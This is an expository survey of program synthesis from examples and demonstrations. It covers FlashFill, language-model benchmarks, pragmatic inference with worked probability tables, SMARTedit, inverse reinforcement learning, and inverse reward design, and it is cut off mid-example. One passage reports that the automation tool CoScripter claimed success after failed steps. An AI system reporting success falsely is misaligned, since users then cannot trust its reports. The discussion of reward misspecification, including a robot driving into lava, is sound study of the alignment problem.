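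Gulwani points out that a spreadsheet user doesn't need the synthesizer to settle all of this, because the column has a finite number of rows and any program that gives the right result on each of them will do. If nobody in the column has a three-word name, for example, the difference between the two programs has no effect. His prototype ran the remaining programs on every row. If their results for a row differed, it filled in the top-ranked one and highlighted the cell so the user could pick another result or type the right one.

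A program that fits all the examples may still give wrong results when someone reuses it on new data. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web pages with their weekly visits and wanted to keep the counts only for pages in a "pictures" folder. The prototype couldn't search for the word "pictures", but it returned a program that got every row right. The program checked whether the address had six slashes, which happened to be true of exactly the pages in that folder. The next week, it would also have kept the count for a publications page stored one folder deeper.

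### What language models changed

Language models removed the need for a special-purpose language. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) had models write ordinary Python from examples alone. Python can mix text and arithmetic, and the model can draw on general knowledge. Given examples that turn "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California", the model can write out a table of the other states, which FlashFill's 2011 language could not supply.

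Models of that time did poorly when simply asked for a program, so Li and Ellis trained one for the task. To make the training data, they started from a small set of problems, had a model generate similar programs and inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. The new model learned to predict each program from its examples. To solve a new problem, it wrote tens or hundreds of programs, software discarded those that contradicted the examples, and the system returned one of the rest at random. Programs are therefore ranked by how often the model writes them, since those it writes more often are more likely to be returned.

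On text-editing problems, this method returned a program that was right on all the held-out inputs 82 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for FlashFill in Excel. The model wrote at least one right program for 88 per cent of the problems. In the 6 per cent that make up the difference, the system returned a wrong program that fitted the examples equally well, so better search would not have helped.

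The model did worse on unfamiliar problems. A smaller version scored 76 per cent when its training problems resembled the test and 59 per cent when they came from an easier collection. Another model, trained to write drawing programs from clean computer graphics, mostly wrote programs that did not fit when shown a hand drawing. Software can detect that kind of failure by checking a program against the examples. Further training on problems from the new collection, using only solutions the model had found itself, recovered some of the loss. Li and Ellis concluded that it was too early to call programming by example solved, partly because benchmarks may leave out the rare tasks that real users bring.

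By 2025, a general model could beat older tools on some tasks without special training. *PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025) gave GPT-4o an example of a table before and after a change and asked for a function that made the same change to other tables. GPT-4o scored 79.7 per cent, while two search-based tools, Foofah and PROSE, scored 57.1 and 47.3. The scores give partial credit for tables with some wrong cells. Each older tool did well on the kind of table it was designed for and worse on the kind the other was designed for, while the language models' performance varied less between the two.

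GPT-4o often failed when the example was ambiguous, including in cases that a human engineer might have understood. Retrying alone did not help (78.6 per cent), but GPT-4o reached 82.7 per cent when the prompt also listed useful operations. It retried only when its program failed to reproduce the example, so a program that reproduced the example but did not do what the user intended was never revised.

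*DatalogBench* (2026) tested newer models on Datalog, a language for querying facts and the relations between them. The models received a request in ordinary language, and adding one worked example raised their average accuracy by about six percentage points. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 75.7 per cent with one example. Synthesizers that learned only from examples reached at most 36.0 per cent, but this gap does not measure skill at learning from examples because the models also had the request. When the models had no example, about a fifth of the programs they wrote ran but computed the wrong result.

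All these scores depend on how thoroughly the programs are tested. According to *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), most research assumes that the examples determine a single program, so it reveals little about what happens when they do not. A fixed set of held-out inputs can also miss faults. If every test name has two words, for example, the test won't show that a program mishandles "John von Neumann". *CodeARC* (2025) instead uses two testing tools to search for an input on which the synthesized program and the hidden original differ. This test is harder to pass by luck, although no tool can find every difference because there is no general procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent.

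*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses CodeARC to test a system that can choose inputs and request their outputs. A language model assigns probabilities to candidate programs, and the system looks for the inputs that will best distinguish them. For most models, this beat letting the language model choose the inputs, by up to 22 percentage points and with up to 10.5 fewer examples. The language model's probabilities limited accuracy because they did not match how often its programs were right. If a wrong program is rated more probable than the intended one, more examples can correct this only if they include an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The system uses the same probabilities to choose its inputs, so it may not find one.

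## Asking why the user chose these examples

When a user gives two examples, the choice of those two over all others is evidence about what the user wants. In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners infer more than a speaker literally says, because they expect the speaker to be truthful, relevant and brief.

Pragmatic program synthesis looks for programs that would lead a person to choose the examples they gave, not just programs that satisfy those examples. Ouyang's slides illustrate this with three cartoon faces: one bare, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If someone asks for "the one with glasses", two faces fit, but most people pick the one without the hat, because a speaker who wanted the other face would have mentioned the hat.

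### The rational speech acts model

In 2012, the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed this reasoning mathematically in their *rational speech acts model*. The model has three parts, each calculated from the one before. Here w is a program (or a face), u is an example (or a description), and n(u) is the number of programs consistent with u.

- The *literal listener* treats every consistent program as equally likely: L₀(w | u) = 1/n(u) if w is consistent with u, and 0 otherwise.
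- The *speaker* favours examples that would lead the literal listener to the right program: S₁(u | w) = L₀(w | u) / Σ L₀(w | u′), summed over all examples u′.
- The *pragmatic listener* favours programs for which that speaker would have chosen this example: L₁(w | u) = S₁(u | w) / Σ S₁(u | w′), summed over all programs w′.

*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) applies the model to the three faces, with "none", "glasses" and "hat" as the only possible descriptions.

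| Step | Glasses only | Glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speaker with this face in mind says "glasses" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "glasses" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Two descriptions are true of the face with the hat: "hat" and "glasses". The literal listener always picks that face on hearing "hat" and picks it half the time on hearing "glasses", so the speaker prefers "hat" by two to one and says "glasses" with probability 1/3.

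Some versions of the model raise the literal listener's probabilities to a power α before calculating the speaker's choices. A higher α represents a speaker who picks the most helpful description more reliably. If α is 3, the pragmatic listener gives the face without the hat a probability of 9/10, the figure on Ouyang's slides.

### Two marks on a row of cells

Pu and colleagues work through a game with more than one example. The program is a segment of adjacent cells in a row of four, so there are ten possible programs. Each example shows the listener whether one cell is occupied or empty.

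The user marks cell 2 as occupied and then cell 3. Four segments fit: 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. The literal listener gives each a probability of 1/4, but most people would guess 2–3, because the marks are at its ends.

The model's speaker gives examples one at a time without repeating any. For the segment 2–3, the calculation goes like this:

1. Four statements are true: cell 1 is empty, cell 2 is occupied, cell 3 is occupied and cell 4 is empty. Each is true of six of the ten segments, so they are equally helpful and the speaker marks cell 2 with probability 1/4.
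2. Three statements remain. "Cell 1 is empty" would leave three possible segments, while "cell 3 is occupied" and "cell 4 is empty" would each leave four. The speaker therefore marks cell 3 with probability (1/4) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.3.
3. The probability of giving both marks in this order is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

The same steps for the other segments give the rest of the table. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.239, gives the last column.

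| Segment | Marks cell 2 first | Then marks cell 3 | Product | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| 1–3 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| 2–4 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.21 |
| 1–4 | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.046 | 0.19 |

The longer segments score lower because a user who meant one of them could have chosen a more informative mark. For 2–4, marking cell 4 after cell 2 would have left only two possibilities, so the absence of that mark lowers that segment's score. The order of the marks also affects the scores. If the user marks cell 3 before cell 2, the scores for 1–3 and 2–4 swap.

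The intended segment's lead is small, but it is enough for a synthesizer that returns only its best guess. Raising α from 1 to 4 widens the lead, giving probabilities of 0.59, 0.29, 0.07 and 0.05. This makes the listener more confident, but its errors are worse if the user chose the marks less carefully than the higher α implies.

### Teaching two robots

Pu and colleagues then built a synthesizer for patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. Its language has 17,976 programs that draw different patterns. Forty-eight people recruited online had to get two robots to reproduce ten patterns each. One robot was a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one, but participants knew them only as white and blue. Participants placed one symbol at a time, and after each symbol the robot showed its best guess at the pattern.

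Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot (95 per cent confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77 per cent found it easier to communicate with. Some wrote that they had to put pebbles around the outside of a pattern to show the literal robot where the pattern ended. Marking opposite corners was enough for the pragmatic robot.

A simulated speaker that followed the model did about equally well with either robot. People did as well as this speaker with the pragmatic robot but worse than it with the literal one. Pu and colleagues conclude that people assume their listener is pragmatic and struggle when it is not.

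The literal robot was a weak baseline, however, because it had no preference among consistent programs, whereas a synthesizer like FlashFill would have ranked them. Pu and colleagues also tested a listener with a simple hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols. It needed 3.80 examples on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic listener. The comparison favored the pragmatic listener, because the examples came from the simulated speaker it was designed to understand. A sensible ranking might therefore provide much of the benefit, though someone has to write it for each new language.

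### The examples people give

The model's speaker is only a theory of how people choose examples. To see how people do choose them, Ouyang and Frank (*Pedagogical learning*, 2017) asked 40 online workers to help a friend learn four rules about strings, such as "exactly five digits" or "starts and ends with square brackets". The workers gave between 1 and 13 examples for each rule and labelled each example as fitting the rule or not.

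Many of the examples that did not fit were *near misses*. Rabold (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, traces the term to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on machine learning. If the concept is an arch, a tower of cubes is a far miss, while a roof on two pillars that touch each other is a near miss. The near miss is more useful because it shows that the gap between the pillars matters.

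One worker taught the bracket rule with "[dog]" as a string that fits and "dog" as one that doesn't, then did the same with "cat" and "123". Workers usually gave related strings like these one after another, and they began the group with a fitting string in 102 of 130 cases. A system that treats the examples as an unordered random sample ignores this grouping and order.

Human learners also benefit from knowing that someone chose the examples to be helpful. Ouyang and Frank describe an earlier experiment in which people taught the position of a rectangle by labelling points inside and outside it. Learners did well with these points, but worse with the same kind of points when the experimenters told them the points were chosen at random.

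Ouyang and Frank then compared a literal and a pragmatic learning program on the workers' examples. The pragmatic program generally did better, in one setting by 0.80 to 0.25, though it had no advantage when α was 1. The test was small, since each of the four rules had only two similar alternatives and the model of the teacher was limited to sets of examples that people had written.

People sometimes give wrong or unhelpful examples. The workers mislabelled 6.6 per cent of theirs, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such mistakes do more harm to a learner that assumes the examples were chosen to help it. One worker gave only the string "tjbuss" to convey "ends in s", and no human learner worked out the rule. According to Ouyang's 2018 paper, human learners recovered the rule from 48 per cent of the example sets.

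That paper also uses an assumption between the literal and the pragmatic. It treats the strings that fit the rule as typical products of it, without assuming that anyone is teaching. The string "abababab" fits both "repeat ab" and "any mix of a and b". But it is only one of the 2⁸ = 256 mixes of that length, so a random mix would seldom produce it, and the narrower rule becomes more likely.

### Regular expressions and the cost of the calculation

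A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Vaithilingam and colleagues tested two kinds of listener on 350 regular expressions for strings of 0s and 1s. Thirty participants each tried to convey four patterns to both kinds of listener.

When participants could give only strings that fit the pattern, they succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic synthesizer and 29 of 60 with the literal one. Such examples can never rule out a broader pattern. Suppose the user means "one or more 0s, then exactly one 1" and gives 01. Every string that fits this pattern also fits "one or more 0s, then any number of 1s". A pragmatic synthesizer can still favour the narrower pattern, because a user who meant the broader one would probably have given a string such as 00 or 0111.

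When participants could also give strings that did not fit, they succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic synthesizer and 58 of 60 with the literal one. So people can get the right program from a literal synthesizer if they can say what to exclude, but it takes more work. Over the whole study, they needed a median of two examples with the pragmatic synthesizer and five with the literal one, and they found it harder to think of strings that did not fit than strings that did. Five participants blamed themselves when the literal synthesizer failed, although all five conveyed the same pattern to the pragmatic one.

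The literal synthesizer again chose at random among the consistent programs. The usual preference for the shortest program would have been useless here, since "any string of 0s and 1s" is the shortest pattern and fits every positive example.

The study used only 350 patterns because the full calculation is slow. For every candidate program, the computer has to go through every other example the user could have given and find all the programs that fit it. On the chicken-and-pig grid, with 17,976 programs and 343 possible examples, a naive calculation takes about 17,976² × 343 steps, or 110 billion, for each example given. Storing intermediate results greatly reduces this number, but most useful languages have far more programs.

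Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, found a shortcut. They proved that when the user gives a single example, one fixed ranking of the programs puts them in the same order as the full calculation. This follows from the formulas above. If w is consistent with u, then

S₁(u | w) = (1/n(u)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ 1/n(u′) over all examples u′ that are true of w.

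Since 1/n(u) is the same for every program that fits u, the pragmatic listener scores these programs in proportion to 1/Z(w), which does not depend on the example. Z is 1/2 for the face with only glasses and 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 for the face with glasses and a hat, so the odds are again three to one in favor of glasses only. A program ranks low if the user could have given many other examples that would have identified it more clearly.

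With one example, pragmatic inference amounts to a ranking like FlashFill's, except that the ranking comes from the available programs and examples rather than from designers or past tasks. With more examples, a fixed ranking may not be enough. Marking cell 2 and then cell 3 favours segment 1–3 over 2–4, but marking cell 3 first favours 2–4, and no single ranking can produce both preferences.

The researchers therefore approximated the full calculation. They simulated many conversations between the model's speaker and listener, recorded how the listener ranked the programs, and adjusted one overall ranking until it agreed with these records as often as possible. The ranking was fast enough to use with 3,500 regular expressions. In a study with eight participants, users succeeded in 94 per cent of tasks with the ranking and 66 per cent with a literal synthesizer.

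They also replayed the examples from the two earlier user studies to see how often each method found the right program.

| Recorded examples | Literal | Fixed ranking | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, given to the literal robot | 64% | 72% | 75% |
| Grid, given to the pragmatic robot | 15% | 50% | 92% |
| Regular expressions, given to the literal robot | 28% | 82% | 88% |
| Regular expressions, given to the pragmatic robot | 13% | 68% | 82% |

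The ranking kept most of the benefit for regular expressions but lost much of it on the grid when people had been talking to the pragmatic robot. Those people gave fewer examples and relied on the robot to infer the rest. The replays somewhat favour the robot from the original conversation, because people stopped once it guessed correctly and their recorded examples cannot change in response to a different robot's mistakes.

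Another approach is to break a program into separate choices, such as a pattern's colour and the position of its left edge, and reason about each independently. Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, found that even a literal listener did better on people's examples this way. People may also think of a pattern as separate features and convey them one at a time. A pragmatic version that used a neural network did worse than the exact calculation, probably because small errors built up.

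A neural network can also learn from pragmatic examples in advance, so it doesn't need the full calculation while a user waits. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) trained a pair of models on a more realistic language of regular expressions. The "speaker" model proposes examples for a target program, and the "listener" model proposes other programs that might fit. The method then applies the rational speech acts formulas to this small set of examples and programs to pick the most informative example. Both models train on the chosen examples, and the process repeats.

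Eleven people tried to convey a total of 340 regular expressions, using up to ten examples to convey each one to one of three synthesizers. A network trained on random examples found 43 per cent of the targets, and one trained on simulated pragmatic examples found 66 per cent. A third, trained further on 400 sets of human-written examples, found 59 per cent, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that it did worse than the second. In one case, the user wanted a 4 followed by at least two As. The network trained on random examples produced "at least one A", while the pragmatic one inferred that a user who meant this would have given "4A" as an example.

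### From examples to instructions

*Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to requests in ordinary language. A language model writes ten programs for an instruction, then writes a new instruction for each program, describing what it does. Suppose the request is "Return the largest number" and one program returns the number furthest from zero. The model might describe that program as "Return the number with the largest absolute value". A user who wanted that program would probably have asked for it in similar words.

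For two programs A and B, the method calculates

[log P(A | request) − log P(A | B's description)] − [log P(B | request) − log P(B | A's description)].

A wins if the result is positive. The final score combines a program's share of wins with the likelihood the model assigns it under all the instructions. Among methods that choose a program without running any code, this one had the highest average accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The models were small or mid-sized and from 2024, so newer models may gain less. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Schuster and colleagues in which pragmatic reasoning gave negative results on spreadsheets.

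A system that chooses the inputs itself, like the one in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, does not need to ask why the user chose them. The number of questions it asks depends on the intended program's initial probability. If that probability is 1/1,024 and each answer provides at least one bit, the system stops within ten questions, though it may stop at the wrong program.

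### When the user is not teaching

A pragmatic listener assumes that the person is trying to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who only wants to reach the goal might take either, while a person who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed will always walk on it.

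Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3 if the robot assumes the person is just walking, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. Zero is too low if the person happened to prefer the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such mistakes. Let H₀ be a person who acts literally and R₀ the robot that responds best to H₀. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. U(H, R) is the payoff that the person and the robot share. Then

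U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with the same person.
2. Teaching works at least as well as acting literally when the robot is R₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with that person.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who is not teaching. This result requires that the robot and the person share a payoff and that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The person need not be perfectly rational, as long as teaching does not lower the payoff. The result also applies to program synthesis if the payoff is the chance of returning the intended program and the literal user labels randomly picked inputs.

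Milli and Dragan checked this with existing data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. People lost points on some colours, and the robot had to infer which ones from a person's path. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would see their path and also received a bonus for the learner's score.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both were paired with people who were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant. This second result is more surprising because the pragmatic robot used a model of teaching that cognitive scientists had fitted to the same kind of behaviour.

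One reason may be that people vary. The literal model better described 90 per cent of the people who were not teaching, but the teaching model better described only 70 per cent of those who were. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

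A more accurate model of people did not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a blend of the two models, which predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. In their small example of how this can happen, one model makes nine observed actions four times as probable as a rival model does, yet it gives the people's true goals a joint probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the rival. The first model is accurate about actions that reveal the goal anyway, but less accurate about the ambiguous action, the only one that requires an inference.

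### What a defender can answer

The theorem compares two mistakes, but it doesn't show that a literal reading is the better choice overall. If p is the probability that the person is teaching, the pragmatic reading is better on average when

p × [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) × [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)].

The theorem guarantees that neither bracket is negative, but it doesn't determine which is larger. If the four payoffs, in the theorem's order, are 0.95, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, a pragmatic robot gains 0.35 when the person is teaching and loses 0.05 when they are not, so it is the better choice if more than one person in eight is teaching.

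Evidence from program synthesis suggests that the gain can be large. In the grid replays, a literal listener found 15 per cent of the patterns from examples meant for a pragmatic robot, and a pragmatic listener found 92 per cent. The loss may be small, since Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu found that both kinds of listener did poorly when the examples were random. But participants in all these user studies had a target program and instructions to convey it, so the studies provide little evidence of how often people teach when nobody asks them to.

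Interaction also makes a wrong guess easier to correct. The people in Milli and Dragan's data could not see what the robot had inferred, whereas the users of these synthesizers saw each guess and could add another example. The pragmatic listener in the rational speech acts model reorders the programs consistent with the examples without ruling any out, so further examples can still move the intended program to the top of the ranking.

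The task affects how likely it is that a user chose examples to teach the synthesizer. A person who writes "12345 fits, 1234 does not" almost certainly did. A spreadsheet user who types "Mr Feynman" next to "Richard Feynman" may have started there only because it was the first row. If the list also contains "John von Neumann", a pragmatic synthesizer could infer that this name needs no special treatment because the user gave no example for it, when the user has not scrolled far enough to see it.

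## Inferring a goal from demonstrations

In *programming by demonstration*, the user does part of a job while a system records their actions, and the system has to write a program that does the rest. Besides the before-and-after strings that FlashFill gets, the system has a record of where the user moved the cursor, what they deleted and in what order.

Suppose someone wants to remove the numbers from a shopping list and starts by deleting "7. " from "7. Milk". The system could learn "delete the first three characters" or "delete everything through the first space". Both programs turn "8. Bread" into "Bread". On "12. Eggs", deleting through the first space gives "Eggs", but deleting three characters leaves a stray space before the word. A macro recorder, which replays the user's keystrokes, would leave the stray space too.

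### SMARTedit

*Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that keeps a version space for each action in the program. SMARTedit compares the text and the cursor position before and after an action and ignores the keystrokes in between, so a user who overshoots the right spot and comes back does not affect what it infers.

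In one SMARTedit example, the user deletes the comments from a web page's code, starting by moving the cursor to the first comment. SMARTedit's explanations for this move include going to row 4 and column 21, going forward 42 characters, going to just after "sample" or "ample", and going to just before the four-character marker that opens a comment. The probability of each explanation depends partly on preferences that the designers set. They considered searching for text more likely than counting rows, and search strings of five characters the most likely.

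These preferences produced a wrong first guess. The word "sample" happened to come before the first comment, and "ample" has five letters, so SMARTedit moved to the end of the word "example" in the next paragraph (probability 36 per cent). The user asked for another guess and got the right one (26 per cent). This ruled out "sample", "ample" and the row and column numbers, and at the third comment SMARTedit chose correctly with a probability of 93 per cent.

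Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive tasks. For 18 of them, it needed only one or two demonstrations to handle all the remaining cases. The worst task, which converted an array of numbers to another format, needed nineteen demonstrations. After two demonstrations the program worked up to the eighteenth case, but the nineteenth crossed a row boundary, where two explanations gave different results for the first time, and the wrong one had the higher probability. Three demonstrations would have been enough if the user had shown the odd case earlier. But people usually start demonstrating a task at the top of the file, and they may not know where the odd cases are.

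### Why people did not use these tools

In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) looks back on SMARTedit and two later systems, drawing on user studies and informal feedback. None had been widely adopted, and Lau considers usability the critical barrier.

SMARTedit had no good way to handle a mistake in a demonstration. One wrong action could leave no program consistent with everything the user had done, so the version space was empty and the user had to start again. The same happened when the user wanted something that SMARTedit's language could not express. A user who did not know how the system worked could not tell what had gone wrong.

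Users also wanted to correct a program directly, for instance by changing a font size, but SMARTedit only accepted more demonstrations. Some of its descriptions were hard to read, such as "set the CharWeight to 1" for making text bold. Users felt they could finish short jobs faster by hand. In the earlier study of six computer science students, the time saved began to exceed the time spent teaching at about 15 repetitions.

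Sheepdog, which learned to configure Windows computers from recordings of experts, stored what it had learned in a statistical model that nobody could read. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau remarks that 99 per cent accuracy is not good enough if the remaining 1 per cent can be destructive. CoScripter, a tool for automating tasks on websites, wrote its programs as plain text that users could read and edit. But when it misinterpreted a step and went wrong, it still reported success, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

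### From actions to rewards

A program that only lists steps is of little use when the steps no longer serve their purpose. When a road closes, someone who has memorised a taxi driver's turns also needs to know that the driver wants to save time in order to choose a suitable detour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* aims to infer such goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the opposite problem of finding the reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal.

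Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that resembles underspecification. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so all routes score the same and a driver's route is optimal whichever one it is. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", but they do make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, just as every program meets a postcondition that is always true.

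Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. This excludes the zero reward, under which nothing beats anything. But people are inconsistent, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sometimes no reward function makes imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the rest. They assign every path a probability instead:

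P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ).

Here f(path) lists the path's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ gives each feature a weight. The product θ · f(path) is the path's reward. Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path whose reward is higher by 1 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely. The name comes from the principle of choosing, among all the distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further preferences.

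Suppose a driver choosing between two routes takes the motorway on eight trips out of ten. A reward of zero makes both routes equally likely. If the motorway's reward is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, its probability is 0.8, and the ten trips become about seven times as probable as under the zero reward. The zero reward therefore explains the trips poorly, and the two trips by the other route count as noise.

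Ziebart and colleagues applied this to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features and tested the learned weights on 7,403 other trips, with the start and destination given. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a prediction based on travel time alone. It matched at least nine-tenths of the real route on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the travel-time prediction. So the drivers' choices reflected more than travel time, though the learned reward still didn't explain a good part of them.

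### Goals and mistakes

The formula treats a driver's departures from the best route as random, but many human errors are systematic. A driver who wrongly believes that a tunnel is slow will avoid it every time, and the inferred goal will include a dislike of tunnels.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate a person's goals from their mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only π. Here are four explanations of the driver who avoids the tunnel:

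| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly this and makes no mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Gets everything wrong |
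| Plans sensibly but with a false belief about the tunnel | Higher for shorter trips | Wants to save time and is mistaken |

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the driver for longer can't show which is right. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour from it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine that knows nothing about the person's reward cannot rely on caution either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

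Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the planner is unknown, which is a different problem from the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a particular kind of planner and show that an observer can then recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different rates of discounting the future. Researchers still study even the older ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, as in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025).

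Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether that would work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that prints it out. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the behaviour, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. The explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
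2. A short, fixed piece of code can construct each of the first three explanations in the table from the behaviour. They are therefore hardly more complex than the behaviour.
3. It follows that no explanation is much simpler than those three.

Preferring simple explanations also doesn't rule out the exact opposite of the right one. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the sensible explanation and have the planner reverse it again before planning, we get a driver who wants long trips but makes them short by mistake. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the explanation's length, but a machine trying to help this driver would make every trip as long as possible.

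Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the first three, because it must describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture and support it by noting that researchers have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

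One could reply that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. But whoever designed that language would already need to know the right explanation.

A more practical reply is that people infer each other's goals every day and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. They cite a 2019 conference submission whose method learns the planner from data, starting by assuming that people are close to rational, with some noise. Researchers could also learn what mistakes people make in tasks where the goal is known, perhaps because the experimenters pay participants to achieve it.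 This would assume that people make the same kinds of mistake when they pursue their own goals.

The driver could also say, "I thought the tunnel was slow." Speech is behaviour too, so in principle an observer could explain it away like any other action. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is mild, and any system that accepts corrections from its users already relies on it. The theorem only rules out learning goals without any assumptions about people.

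### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer can also write a reward function instead of demonstrating the task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a machine should treat even a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function covers those and the target. The robot then comes across lava. Her reward function includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight into the lava.

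Let w* be the weights that describe what Alice really wants and w̃ the ones she wrote. M̃ is the training environment, meaning the situations she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is the path the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃, φ(ξ) counts the path's features, such as cells of grass, and E is the average over such paths. Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she likes in the training environment. The number β says how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the true ones:

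P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's reward function, and φ̃ is the average feature count that her reward function produces in M̃. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. The reasoning is the same as in pragmatic inference, with Alice as the speaker and her reward function as the example she chose.

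To see the formula at work, suppose that Alice could write only two reward functions. One has a penalty for grass, which makes the robot go round a lawn, and the other has no penalty, so the robot crosses it. She writes the penalty. With β = 1 and both possible wishes equally likely at the start, the calculation is:

| What Alice wants | Value of going round | Value of crossing | Chance that she writes the penalty | Probability afterwards |
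|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass protected | 4 | 1 | e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95 | 0.89 |
| No concern for grass | 4 | 6 | e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶) = 0.12 | 0.11 |

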